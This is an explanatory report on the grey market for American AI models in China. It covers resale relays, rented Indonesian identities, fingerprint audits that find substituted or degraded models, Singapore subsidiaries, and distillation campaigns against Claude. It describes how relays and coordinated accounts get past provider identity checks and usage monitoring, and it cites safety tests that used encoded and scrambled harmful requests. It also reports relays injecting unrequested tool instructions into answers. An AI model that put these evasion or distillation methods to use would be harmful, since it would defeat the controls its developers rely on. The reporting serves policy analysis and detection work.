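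The study can't show how common overcounting is in China. It covers only relays that had English websites and accepted a credit card or PayPal, which rules out most of the relays that the student would consider. The sample also deliberately includes ten relays that charged at least as much as the official API.

A relay can save more money by answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. The discount is then partly illusory, because the relay's price and the official price are for different models.

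### The sale of customers' logs

The prompts and answers that an operator keeps may also be worth money. Logs from coding agents are especially valuable because they contain long chains of reasoning, real engineering decisions and solutions that a person has checked. Another developer could use them for distillation. According to Qian, several Chinese developers say that selling access merely attracts customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. She thinks a relay has to sell its logs to charge just 10% or even 5% of the official price.

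A very low price is weak evidence that a relay sells its customers' data. If an operator who relies on split subscriptions pays 10 cents for a dollar's worth of tokens and sells them for 5, they would have to sell the logs from that usage for at least 5 cents to break even. But an operator with free credits or stolen cards may pay almost nothing for tokens and can charge 5 cents without selling any logs. The seller in Okta's investigation charged as little as 5% of the official price and attributed the discount entirely to bonus credits.

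The direct evidence is also thin. Qian says nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, or who would buy them. She found several public datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning with no clear source, but anyone with a Claude account could have produced them. Okta says selling prompts is an incentive for relay operators, but it cites Qian's article for this, so it isn't a second source. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who called distillation a multi-billion-yuan industry but refused to name any company. The same user claimed 20 TB of traffic on the first day online.

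Customers can't find out whether a relay stores their conversations by testing it, because an operator can store a conversation and still return a perfect answer. The Dragos experiment showed that theft of customers' text is a real risk, but the thieves there used the planted passwords, which is different from selling conversations as training data.

### The rented-identity trade

A relay needs accounts to get its cheap tokens from, and since April 2026 some accounts have required a real person with a real ID. In December, Francis Cheng, a technology journalist based in Hong Kong, reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Chinese resellers were travelling through Indonesia, where Anthropic does offer Claude, and recruiting villagers to open and verify accounts for customers in China. Cheng matched the resellers' own photographs and videos to places on Java and Sumatra.

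Others found the work online. A 24-year-old woman told Cheng that she had answered an offer on social media and joined a group chat, where brokers gave her an email address and a payment card. She used them to open a Claude account and buy a subscription, but never learned who would use the account. She earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, which she put at 3% of her monthly income.

A university student did the same job and then started recruiting others. Each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah (a little under $3). The recruit got 30,000 and she kept 20,000. She estimated that she had invited about 20 people. Some of the payment cards failed, and some recruits had to pass a face check, with the job ending if the check failed.

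Buyers pay several times what recruits receive. On November 8, an Indonesian publication counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers who offered help with Claude's identity check. A price-tracking site showed 17 of them in stock, starting at 65 yuan, or about $10. One seller offered IDs from Bangladesh, the Philippines, Kenya or Indonesia and warned that Claude might ban the account straight after the check, with no refund. Another shop charged a one-time fee of $20 for verification. A recruit paid 30,000 rupiah would receive about 8% of that fee, although Cheng doesn't establish that the student's recruits worked for this shop. The seller also has to pay for recruiters, failed checks and dead payment cards out of its share.

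The trade could start so quickly because crypto exchanges had already created a market for other people's identities. Many exchanges also require ID and refuse customers from some countries. One broker told Cheng that he had arranged identity checks for crypto customers before taking Claude orders, and that "for the most part, it was the same people overseas doing the work". Another man involved in recruiting in Indonesia wrote that the team had been in the same village the year before, verifying accounts for an exchange.

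Prices seem to have fallen since 2019, when reporters watched an investor in Beijing pay 600 yuan for someone else's documents so that he could join a token sale. In November 2026, the cheapest Claude check cost a buyer 65 yuan, about 89% less, though the Beijing purchase may not have been typical of its time. Cheng calculates a drop of about 98% by comparing the 600 yuan with a 2024 advertisement that offered Indonesians 30,000 rupiah per check, but that was the amount a recruit received, not the price a buyer paid.

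The people who lend their identities are paid a dollar or two, which hardly covers the risks. Qian warns that someone who collects a face and an ID for a Claude account can resell them to open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes. The person whose identity was used may then have to explain a loan or a crime she knows nothing about. Qian doesn't document a case involving a Claude recruit, but she reports that there was already a market for such data. Dealers sold iris scans for under $30 from people in Cambodia and Kenya who had signed up for Worldcoin, a project that verified people by their eyes.

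The Claude account also creates risks for the recruit, a villager in Indonesia. If the buyer tries to build malware with it, Anthropic's records lead to her. If the card from the group chat was stolen, the account that used it is in her name. If Anthropic bans her, she may have trouble getting her own account later. The recruits Cheng spoke to knew little about these risks. Bagong Suyanto, a sociologist at Airlangga University, told him that Indonesians who do informal work often don't ask who is paying, especially when the sum is small.

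### Why a private account can cost more

A customer who wants an official account to herself does pay the usual premium for a restricted product. The listings below come from Qian and Cheng, with prices converted at the exchange rate of the time.

| What the seller offered | Seller's price | Official price |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled tokens through a relay, May 2026 | 1 yuan (15 cents) per dollar's worth | $1 |
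| Claude Pro through an unofficial copy of the website, 2025 | 65 yuan ($9) a month | $20 a month in 2025 |
| Private Claude Pro account, 2025 | 199 yuan ($27) a month | $20 a month in 2025 |
| Claude Pro account, November 2026 | $80 a month | $20 a month in 2025 |
| Claude Max account, November 2026 | $180 a month | $200 a month in May 2026 |

These listings offer different things. The private Pro account in 2025 came with a VPN service, which accounts for some of the extra $7. The shop with the $80 listing charged its $20 verification fee separately. A social media description of its service called the account a rental that both the customer and the person who registered it could use, so even this account may not have been fully private. The Max listing is cheaper than the official plan, but Anthropic has sold Max in more than one size, and the shop may have meant a smaller one. If it meant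 the same plan, the price is odd for a seller who bought it honestly.

Still, the price difference between the pooled and private Pro listings makes sense. A pool operator can spread the cost of an account over many customers and sell nearly all of its allowance. A private buyer pays for the whole allowance, used or not, and for the seller's time. The broker who moved from crypto to Claude gives relay and pool operators a bulk rate and charges individuals more, because they bring him only one or two accounts and need more attention.

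Some customers pay the premium because they want to know which model they are getting. Xiaopai Liu, who founded an AI image generator company, told Cheng that he usually needs six or seven Max accounts. He opened some himself and bought others. At $190 each, seven accounts would cost him about $1,330 a month, less than a fifth of what he says a very good programmer earns. A wrong answer from a substituted model could easily cost him more than he saved by using a relay.

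Paying more doesn't guarantee a working account. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid a reseller 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Max account after Anthropic had banned two of his. The login came with a Google account, but someone had already changed its password, and he never got into Claude. The seller offered a refund after he complained in public, but he was still waiting for it when Cheng wrote about it.

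The identity check also costs a private customer proportionally more than it costs a pool. For the student who wants her own Pro account, a $20 verification fee equals a month's subscription at the 2025 price. For a pool operator who pays $10 to verify a Max account with $2,000 worth of tokens, the check adds half a cent to the cost of each dollar's worth. A ban would cost him much more. If Anthropic closes the account after a week, when he has sold only $500 worth of tokens, his $200 subscription has cost him 40 cents per dollar's worth, while his customers pay 15 cents. He avoids that loss if he gets a refund or never paid with his own money. Otherwise, Anthropic can raise relay prices more by finding pooled accounts quickly than by asking for a passport at sign-up.

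## What buyers receive: genuine, outdated and substituted models

A customer who pays a relay for Claude may get the model she paid for, an older version, or another company's model. Advertisements and customer reviews can't show which one she got. The best evidence comes from researchers who bought access themselves and compared the answers with official ones.

### Old models on sale

In spring 2025, Qian found a listing on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, with 27 different prices for access to Claude. The price depended on the number of days, the version of Claude, and whether the buyer got an official account or a copy of the website. One option was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February, so the listing was up to date. Sellers of OpenAI's models were already offering o1 alongside its successor, o3, at different prices.

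By December 2025 the gap was wider. The price lists in *Real Money, Fake Models* show three relays selling a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini alongside GPT-5 from August 2025. OpenAI still sold both at the time, so offering the older model was not suspicious.

People also knowingly choose old models. In November 2025, customers of the lawful aggregator OpenRouter used more tokens from GPT-4o-mini than from GPT-5. Price is an obvious reason, since OpenAI charged $0.60 per million output tokens for the older model and $10 for the newer one. A company may also keep the model it tested its software with, and a researcher may need a particular version to repeat an experiment.

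A seller can supply an old model until its developer retires it and stops answering requests for it. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own API in October 2025, but in 2026 a seller with over 2,200 orders was still advertising the Claude 3.5 range. Cloud companies set their own retirement dates, so a relay with a cloud account might have had the model for a little longer. After that, anyone who ordered Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have received something else. The seller may have been cheating, or may have kept an outdated listing because a new one would show no past orders.

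The replacement isn't always worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that two relays selling Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave answers that looked like those of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the two charged 71 cents per million input tokens and $2.90 per million output tokens for the model it sold as 2.0 Flash, but only 9 cents and $2.00 for the one it sold as 2.5 Flash. Its customers who asked for the old model may therefore have paid more for the same model.

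### How a fingerprint test works

Asking a model for its name is a poor test, because a relay can add hidden instructions that tell the model what to answer. Researchers instead look for patterns in its output that are hard to fake, an approach they call fingerprinting.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test for substituted models. When asked to pick a random number from a list, a language model tends to pick some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 60 out of 100 attempts, while the relay's model picks it in 20. That difference is too large to be luck, so the two are behaving differently. Each test used five questions of this kind and 250 requests, and cost less than 5 cents. It usually detected a complete swap between any two of the 16 models tested.

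Obscure facts can serve the same purpose. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge that it answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Two models may both know the height of Mount Everest, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake about a minor peak.

Both methods compare the relay with a trusted source of the advertised model. LLMmap, the tool used in *Real Money, Fake Models*, instead sends a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with stored profiles of 60 models, and returns the closest match. It also gives a distance, which shows how close the match is. If the relay runs a model outside those 60, LLMmap still returns the nearest one on its list.

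### The CISPA audit

*Real Money, Fake Models*, a paper from the German information security research centre CISPA, first measured how many researchers used relays, which it calls shadow APIs. Of 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one relay. The CISPA team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the relays' web addresses and followed up each new address they found.

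They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed venues. The 21 out of 92, or 23%, is a better guide to how common the practice was, because the 187 papers came from a search for known addresses. They counted 15 of the 17 services as run by individuals with no verifiable identity, including one that a laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university had set up. That service listed the source of some of its models as unknown. Four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

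Between September and December 2025, the researchers fully audited only three services, chosen because they were popular and accessible and offered the right models. They tested eight models at each, or 24 endpoints in total (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). The results therefore don't apply to the other 14 services, and they don't show that any of the 187 papers reached a wrong conclusion.

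LLMmap identified a different model from the one claimed at 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%). At three more it identified the claimed model, but the distance was more than 1.25 times that of the official version. The 11 mismatches were of very different kinds.

| What the answers resembled | Endpoints | Advertised model and closest match |
|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another company | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B at two services; GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B; DeepSeek-Chat matched Gemma 2 9B |
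| The same company's model without extended reasoning | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat at two services |
| An older version of the same model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat matched a version from March 2025 |
| A newer or larger model from the same company | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at two services; GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o; GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 |

Seven of the 11 look like downgrades, and only one is a clear case of an old version sold under a newer name. Saving money seems an unlikely motive for the two DeepSeek-Reasoner failures, because DeepSeek charged the same price per token for both models. The relays may have failed to pass on the setting that turns on reasoning.

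One service failed on five of its eight models, another on four and the third on two. The third also sold some access that it labelled as distilled or degraded, but the researchers chose the versions it described as official. A customer who picked its cheaper options might have fared worse.

#### The medical test

LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three relays, although one match was among the three with an unusually large distance. Yet on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the model averaged about 37% correct through the relays, compared with 83.82% for the official Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than the official model on a legal test.

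The researchers suspect, but couldn't confirm, that the relays served the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money. The three relays each agreed with the official model on between 49.57% and 49.65% of medical questions, which suggests a common cause. They may all have bought from the same supplier, or something in the test may have affected all three in the same way.

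Relays didn't degrade every model. GPT-5-mini answered 1,017 of the medical questions correctly through one relay and 1,005 through OpenAI in the first run. A customer who tried a relay only with GPT-5-mini would not have discovered the problem with Gemini.

#### Safety behaviour

The CISPA researchers also sent harmful requests disguised in several ways and had another model score each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1. When they encoded their requests to GPT-5-mini, answers from one relay scored 0.04 on one set of requests and 0.05 on another, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 from the official service. These are large relative increases, but almost all the answers were still harmless.

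The differences in the other direction were much larger. Against an attack that scrambles the letters of a request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the relays about 0.67. The relays may have scored lower because a model with reduced reasoning is worse at unscrambling the request, which would fit their poor medical results, rather than because they had better safeguards. A safety researcher who tested Gemini through one of these relays would have concluded that it was harder to misuse than it was.

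### What a failed fingerprint proves

A failed fingerprint test means that either the relay's answers differ from the official model's or the test was wrong. It doesn't prove which model the relay used or that the operator meant to deceive anyone. The operator may have bought access from a supplier who swapped the model without telling them.

The genuine model can also fail if the relay changes how it runs. Hidden instructions, a different reasoning setting, stored answers or a web search can change what the customer sees. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly with an instruction about when to refuse, and 20 after they removed it. They didn't design the trial to isolate the cause, but it shows how badly a genuine model might do on such a test. Miao and colleagues also found that small changes in settings made some models fail.

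The bigger dispute is over how often LLMmap is wrong. The CISPA researchers set up endpoints with known models, and LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine ones 3% of the time, but there were only three of them. When Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 16 genuine endpoints, it wrongly flagged five. When they varied the instructions and settings, it flagged 19 of 30. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but they also tested many more genuine models.

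The result depends on which of these error rates applies. If all 24 endpoints had been honest, a 3% error rate would have produced about one false alarm. Fang and colleagues' rate of 5 in 16 would have produced seven or eight, so 11 failures would not be very surprising. The 46% failure rate is therefore too uncertain to use as a rate of fraud, even for these three services.

A second statistical test checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. The CISPA researchers used it in 66 comparisons and found a difference in 40. But when Fang and colleagues ran it on genuine models with changed settings, it also found a difference in 29 of 30 cases. The test detects changes in answers well, but it can't reliably show that someone has swapped the model.

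Individual cases can still be convincing when different kinds of evidence agree. The model one relay sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, failed the second test and did far worse than the official model on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B is also weak there, scoring 3% against 14% for the official GPT-4o-mini. The two scored 43% and 45% on graduate-level science questions, so a customer who asked only those would hardly have noticed the difference.

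The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is much less convincing. GLM-4-9B is a small model with 9 billion parameters and should do far worse than GPT-5 at competition mathematics, yet the two relays scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. They may have used another strong model that wasn't on LLMmap's list, or the real GPT-5 with different settings.

### Later audits

The CISPA study didn't test Claude, the model that matters most for Anthropic's controls. Three later audits looked at other services, and two tested Claude.

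Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined 10 commercial services and reported silent model substitutions, lost conversation history and billing errors. They used a different method, checking how a model reasons towards an answer as well as whether the answer is right. Their result supports the claim that substitution happens beyond the three services in the CISPA study.

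Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six platforms and flagged seven. Six were for Claude models, although two of those were close to the threshold. On the worst platform, about 48% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official ones, while the official model differed from its own earlier answers 4.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed on all six platforms. Claude may have been flagged more often because its accounts are harder to get and keep, which gives relays more to gain from replacing it.

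This audit is stronger evidence than the CISPA fingerprints because its method made fewer mistakes in trials. The method flagged none of 16 genuine endpoints and caught all 155 swaps that would make commercial sense for a relay. Fang and colleagues still describe a flag as a reason to investigate, because they could not see what was running behind the platforms.

In the most recent audit, Wu and colleagues also checked the answers from their 20 relays. For each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, they chose 25 questions that the model could answer but cheaper models often could not, and asked each question five times. The official Opus 5 got about 99% right, while two of the relays got about 41%. They flagged nine of the 20 relays for at least one model.

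A repeat test 11 to 18 days later flagged six of the nine relays again, including all five with large token surpluses. If hidden instructions caused the surpluses, those instructions might also explain some of the wrong answers, even if the relays had not changed the model.

One relay that had passed the first round did much worse on Astra in the second. In some of its answers, the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and the February 2026 Super Bowl had not yet been played, while other answers to the same questions were correct. This suggests the relay sent some requests to a model with older knowledge, although the customer paid the same price for all of them.

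Such mixing is hard to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, and their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. When the relay replaced half the answers, the test detected it 78% of the time. A relay might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, and it applies only to the period of the test.

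Wu and colleagues also looked for a more dangerous kind of tampering, in which a relay adds malicious software or commands to a model's answer. They found none in 3,332 responses to ordinary coding requests. But four relays returned instructions to use a software tool even though the researchers had explicitly turned tools off. The researchers did not carry out the instructions and could not tell where they came from.

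#### Whether a higher price helps

The audits differ on whether customers can avoid substitution by paying more. The CISPA researchers found no link between price and accuracy across their 24 endpoints. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten cheap relays, compared with two of ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

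Fang and colleagues made the most useful comparison, because they bought the same model at two prices from the same platforms. For Opus 4.6, they flagged the cheap version on five of seven platforms and the expensive version on one. When a seller offers both, paying more probably improves a customer's chances of getting the real model, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why a listing is not proof of access

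The most popular Claude seller that Qian found in 2025 had more than 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. Buyers wrote that Claude had helped them pass computer science courses and get into PhD programmes. These reviews show customers found the product useful, but a capable Chinese model might also have helped them pass, and Qian reported that some sellers disguised Chinese models as American ones. China's Ministry of State Security later also warned about bait-and-switch models, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*.

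Sales figures are also weak evidence because some sellers got around censorship by listing ChatGPT access as a book for 1 to 10 yuan. Buyers paid this small amount to show interest, then arranged the real purchase in a private chat. The number of such orders is therefore a poor guide to how many people went on to buy access, and it gives no information about what they received.

Advertisements and sales of Claude access should not count as cases of a barred user reaching Claude, because they show only what a seller claimed to offer and that somebody paid for it. Screenshots of output that names the model as Claude should not count either, nor should good answers that several models could have written.

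A customer who logs into an official account on Anthropic's own website deals with Anthropic directly, so no relay can swap the model. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, which is good evidence that those relays had some real access, although they may not have used it for every customer. The audits also found many endpoints that behaved just like the official model. Relays do get barred users to real American models, but the number of listings or customers overstates how often.

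### Offers of held-back models

The risk of a false claim is greater for a restricted model such as Mythos, because few buyers have used the real one. The listings and audits described above all concern models on general sale. TechRadar, for example, mentions grey-market access to Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos. No audit appears to have tested a relay's offer of Mythos, so any advertisement for it would be unverified.

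An offer of Mythos access would be difficult to verify. A fingerprint test compares a relay's answers with those of the official model, and only approved customers can get official answers from Mythos. Even they would have trouble telling Mythos 5.2 from Fable 5.2, because the two are the same underlying model and should give similar answers to obscure factual questions and show much the same response patterns. A relay could sell ordinary Fable access as Mythos at a higher price and still pass most of the tests that researchers have used on relays.

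Mythos and Fable would respond differently to requests that Fable's filters block, such as a request for a working exploit. If the relay's model refused or returned an answer from Opus 4.8, the customer would have good reason to think she had bought Fable. If it complied, she still couldn't be sure she had Mythos, because an open-weight model with its safeguards removed might comply too. A convincing test would have to show both that the model behaves like Fable on ordinary questions and that it fulfills requests Fable's filters block.

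## Subsidiaries, shell companies and distillation

A Chinese company with a subsidiary in Singapore may not need a relay to use an American model. The subsidiary can ask the developer for a contract in its own name and pay the official price. Some developers accept such customers.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both developers confirmed it. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms that the US government accuses of links to the Chinese military. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* says the sales were legal. OpenAI told the newspaper, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." Google conceded that determined users can get around geographic limits. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not respond.

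OpenAI's policy of serving some Chinese-owned companies abroad depends on its ability to catch misuse by customers it knows. Its suspension of Alibaba-linked API users in June is some evidence that it can, and it reported the suspected distillation to the US government. OpenAI disclosed the suspension after the Financial Times contacted the company, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. But the users may have collected the answers they wanted before OpenAI cut them off.

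A Singapore office isn't suspicious in itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both set up applied AI labs there, and Tencent has increased its investment (Ang, 2026, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*). Alibaba's subsidiary could use GPT to answer shoppers in Jakarta without anyone in China using the model. But if the subsidiary passed its access to engineers at Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou, OpenAI might see only an approved customer connecting from Singapore. OpenAI has confirmed that the subsidiaries had access, but not who inside each company used it.

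### Export law and contract terms

A Singapore subsidiary of Tencent that buys GPT openly, with OpenAI's approval, breaks neither US export law nor OpenAI's terms. If it buys Claude, it still breaks no export law, but it violates Anthropic's ownership rule. If it trains a competing model on the answers, it breaches its contract even if it got access honestly. If it lies about its owners, it may also commit fraud.

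US export controls mostly restrict named companies and places. The 1260H list instead restricts the Department of Defense's own purchases and companies that do business with the US government, according to the Atlantic Council. It doesn't stop an American developer from selling to a listed firm or its Singapore subsidiary.

The US government did briefly try to control the models themselves, through the Commerce Department's June directive, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable and Mythos. In a parliamentary question published by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), a member of parliament described the directive as an order barring foreign access and asked how Singapore would secure access in future. An order that broad closes the subsidiary route, but it also shuts out customers in friendly countries. Commerce lifted the restrictions after less than three weeks, and Anthropic restored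 access on July 1.

Reports disagree about which US restrictions remained. The Next Web and Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* both reported in July that US rules still restricted GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos. The Atlantic Council described a return to letting each company choose its customers. All three agree there was no general ban on selling AI services to Chinese-owned firms abroad.

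That still seems to have been true in September, when US security agencies described unauthorised Chinese access as a violation of developers' terms of use and asked the developers to act. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that a House committee had advanced on April 22, would create a public list of companies that copy American models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill would punish distillation, but it wouldn't in itself stop a subsidiary from buying access for ordinary work. The Atlantic Council suggested expanding the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, which is meant to extend restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own.

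### Shell companies

Tencent's subsidiary has a known parent, so Anthropic can refuse it. A shell company, which has little or no business of its own, can hide its real owner. A barred firm could use a shell to sign an enterprise contract or to open an account with a cloud company that offers Claude. The shell could supply a genuine legal name, address and registration number, and Anthropic would still have to find out who owned it.

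There is little public evidence that companies use subsidiaries or shell companies to get restricted AI models. The Atlantic Council mentions reports that Anthropic cracked down on distillation carried out through Singapore-based subsidiaries, but it gives no example of a shell company signing a contract. Its main evidence comes from the spyware market, which its researchers mapped for the years 1992 to 2024. They found that vendors repeatedly set up companies in other countries to avoid restrictions at home. After QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, became subject to export controls, it used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers.

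Chip controls offer a closer parallel. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, found that Chinese companies get around them through the cloud, by renting computers abroad that contain chips they can't import. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that these companies still have to customise models for Chinese clients at home, because they may not move private data out of the country. The same rule would presumably discourage a foreign shell from sending a Chinese client's records to Claude.

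These cases make shell contracts plausible but don't show how common such contracts are. A company that only wants cheap access can use a relay without setting up a business. A shell makes more sense for a buyer who needs a dependable supply of the real model, such as a laboratory that wants to copy Claude. Answers from a cheap substitute would train the laboratory's own model to imitate the wrong one.

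### How distillation works

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that distils a model without permission uses much the same method but has to get the stronger model's answers through an API or a subscription.

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to fix software bugs better. It collects thousands of broken programs and asks Claude to repair each one. It runs the repaired programs, discards those that still fail, and keeps the rest as training examples. The training software then gives the laboratory's model a broken program and the beginning of Claude's answer. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the next token Claude wrote more probable, and repeats this for every token in every example. Eventually the model tends to produce similar repairs for programs it has never seen, although the laboratory never gets Claude's parameters.

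The steps that lead to an answer are often more useful for distillation than the answer itself, because the new model can learn to apply them to other problems. Anthropic says DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have produced them. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's own reasoning.

A laboratory can also use Claude to set and grade tasks for a model in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which could supply those scores. Anthropic also says some campaigns try to generate tens of thousands of tasks with Claude.

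One example changes a model very little, so a laboratory needs many examples that cover the skill from different angles. Sending all the requests through one account would run into usage limits and attract attention, and a single ban would end the project. Spreading them over many accounts avoids these problems and makes each account look more innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

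### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running such campaigns against Claude. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee. The averages below come from dividing Anthropic's figures.

| Accused company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account |
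|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Moonshot alone | "Hundreds" | Over 3.4 million | About 3,800 to 17,000, if "hundreds" means 200 to 900 |
| Alibaba | About 25,000 | Nearly 29 million | About 1,160 |

An average of 670 exchanges per account is low. Over 30 days it comes to about 22 a day, although Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted. If each step of a coding agent counts as an exchange, a programmer whose agent takes 150 steps a day would pass 670 in less than a week and 1,160 in about eight days. A per-account limit strict enough to stop the average account in these campaigns would therefore also stop many ordinary customers.

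A lower limit would mainly force a laboratory to get more accounts. If Anthropic had halved the allowance of every account, the three laboratories might have needed another 24,000. At the lowest price advertised in November for passing Claude's identity check, about $10, verifying those extra accounts would cost $240,000, or 1.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. The laboratories would also have to pay for the subscriptions, but a company that trains large models could afford this.

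Usage also varied widely around the average. Moonshot's accounts were much busier, so a limit would have inconvenienced Moonshot more than the others. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, while DeepSeek made just over 150,000. Anthropic also reports that one relay network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If those accounts are among the 24,000, most of the total belonged to a reseller rather than a laboratory, and banning them would also have cut off people who only wanted help with their code.

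A provider therefore has to look for coordination between accounts. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and that it used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Request metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

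These details make the accusations more credible than a total alone would, but Anthropic's announcement didn't include the records behind them. Anthropic is the only source for the numbers of accounts and exchanges, in both February and June. It competes with the accused companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls it already supported. Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Lawfare reports that Google described an extraction attempt involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. These reports support the claim that unauthorised distillation happens, but they can't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

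The accused companies have said little in public. Il Sole 24 Ore reported in July that Alibaba had not commented on the distillation claim but was asking a US court to remove it from the 1260H list, calling its listing "arbitrary and capricious". The Chinese government has called such accusations "groundless", according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

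Many people who reacted to the February claims accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The accusation is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it doesn't affect whether the three laboratories did what Anthropic described.

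### The memorandum and the advisory

The White House took up the accusation on April 23 in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Besides proxy accounts, it describes jailbreaking (wording requests to get past a model's safeguards) as a way to expose proprietary information. Kratsios promised to share information about these campaigns with American developers and help them coordinate. Lawfare called the promised actions underwhelming.

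On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three laboratories from February, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

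The advisory carries more authority than a competitor's complaint, but some of its details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 from late 2024 to mid-2025, yet its list of sources includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or their dates may be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have used without evading an access control. The agencies may also have relied on information from the developers, which would make the advisory only partly independent of the earlier accusations.

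Its advice on detection is useful but would also flag activity other than distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as use around the clock without idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. A relay that serves hundreds of programmers from a few accounts would look the same. The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. If a developer does this to a relay's account, the relay's customers may get poor answers even though the operator has forwarded every request honestly. A researcher testing the relay could mistake the developer's countermeasure for fraud by the operator.

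### How much distillation contributes

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategies. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a laboratory can collect a lot of data without that data accounting for most of its model's ability. Developers typically train a large model on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens from American models would be a small part of the training data. Those tokens could still have a large effect, because laboratories use such examples late in training to teach particular skills. MiniMax's quick move to the new Claude model suggests that it valued the data highly.

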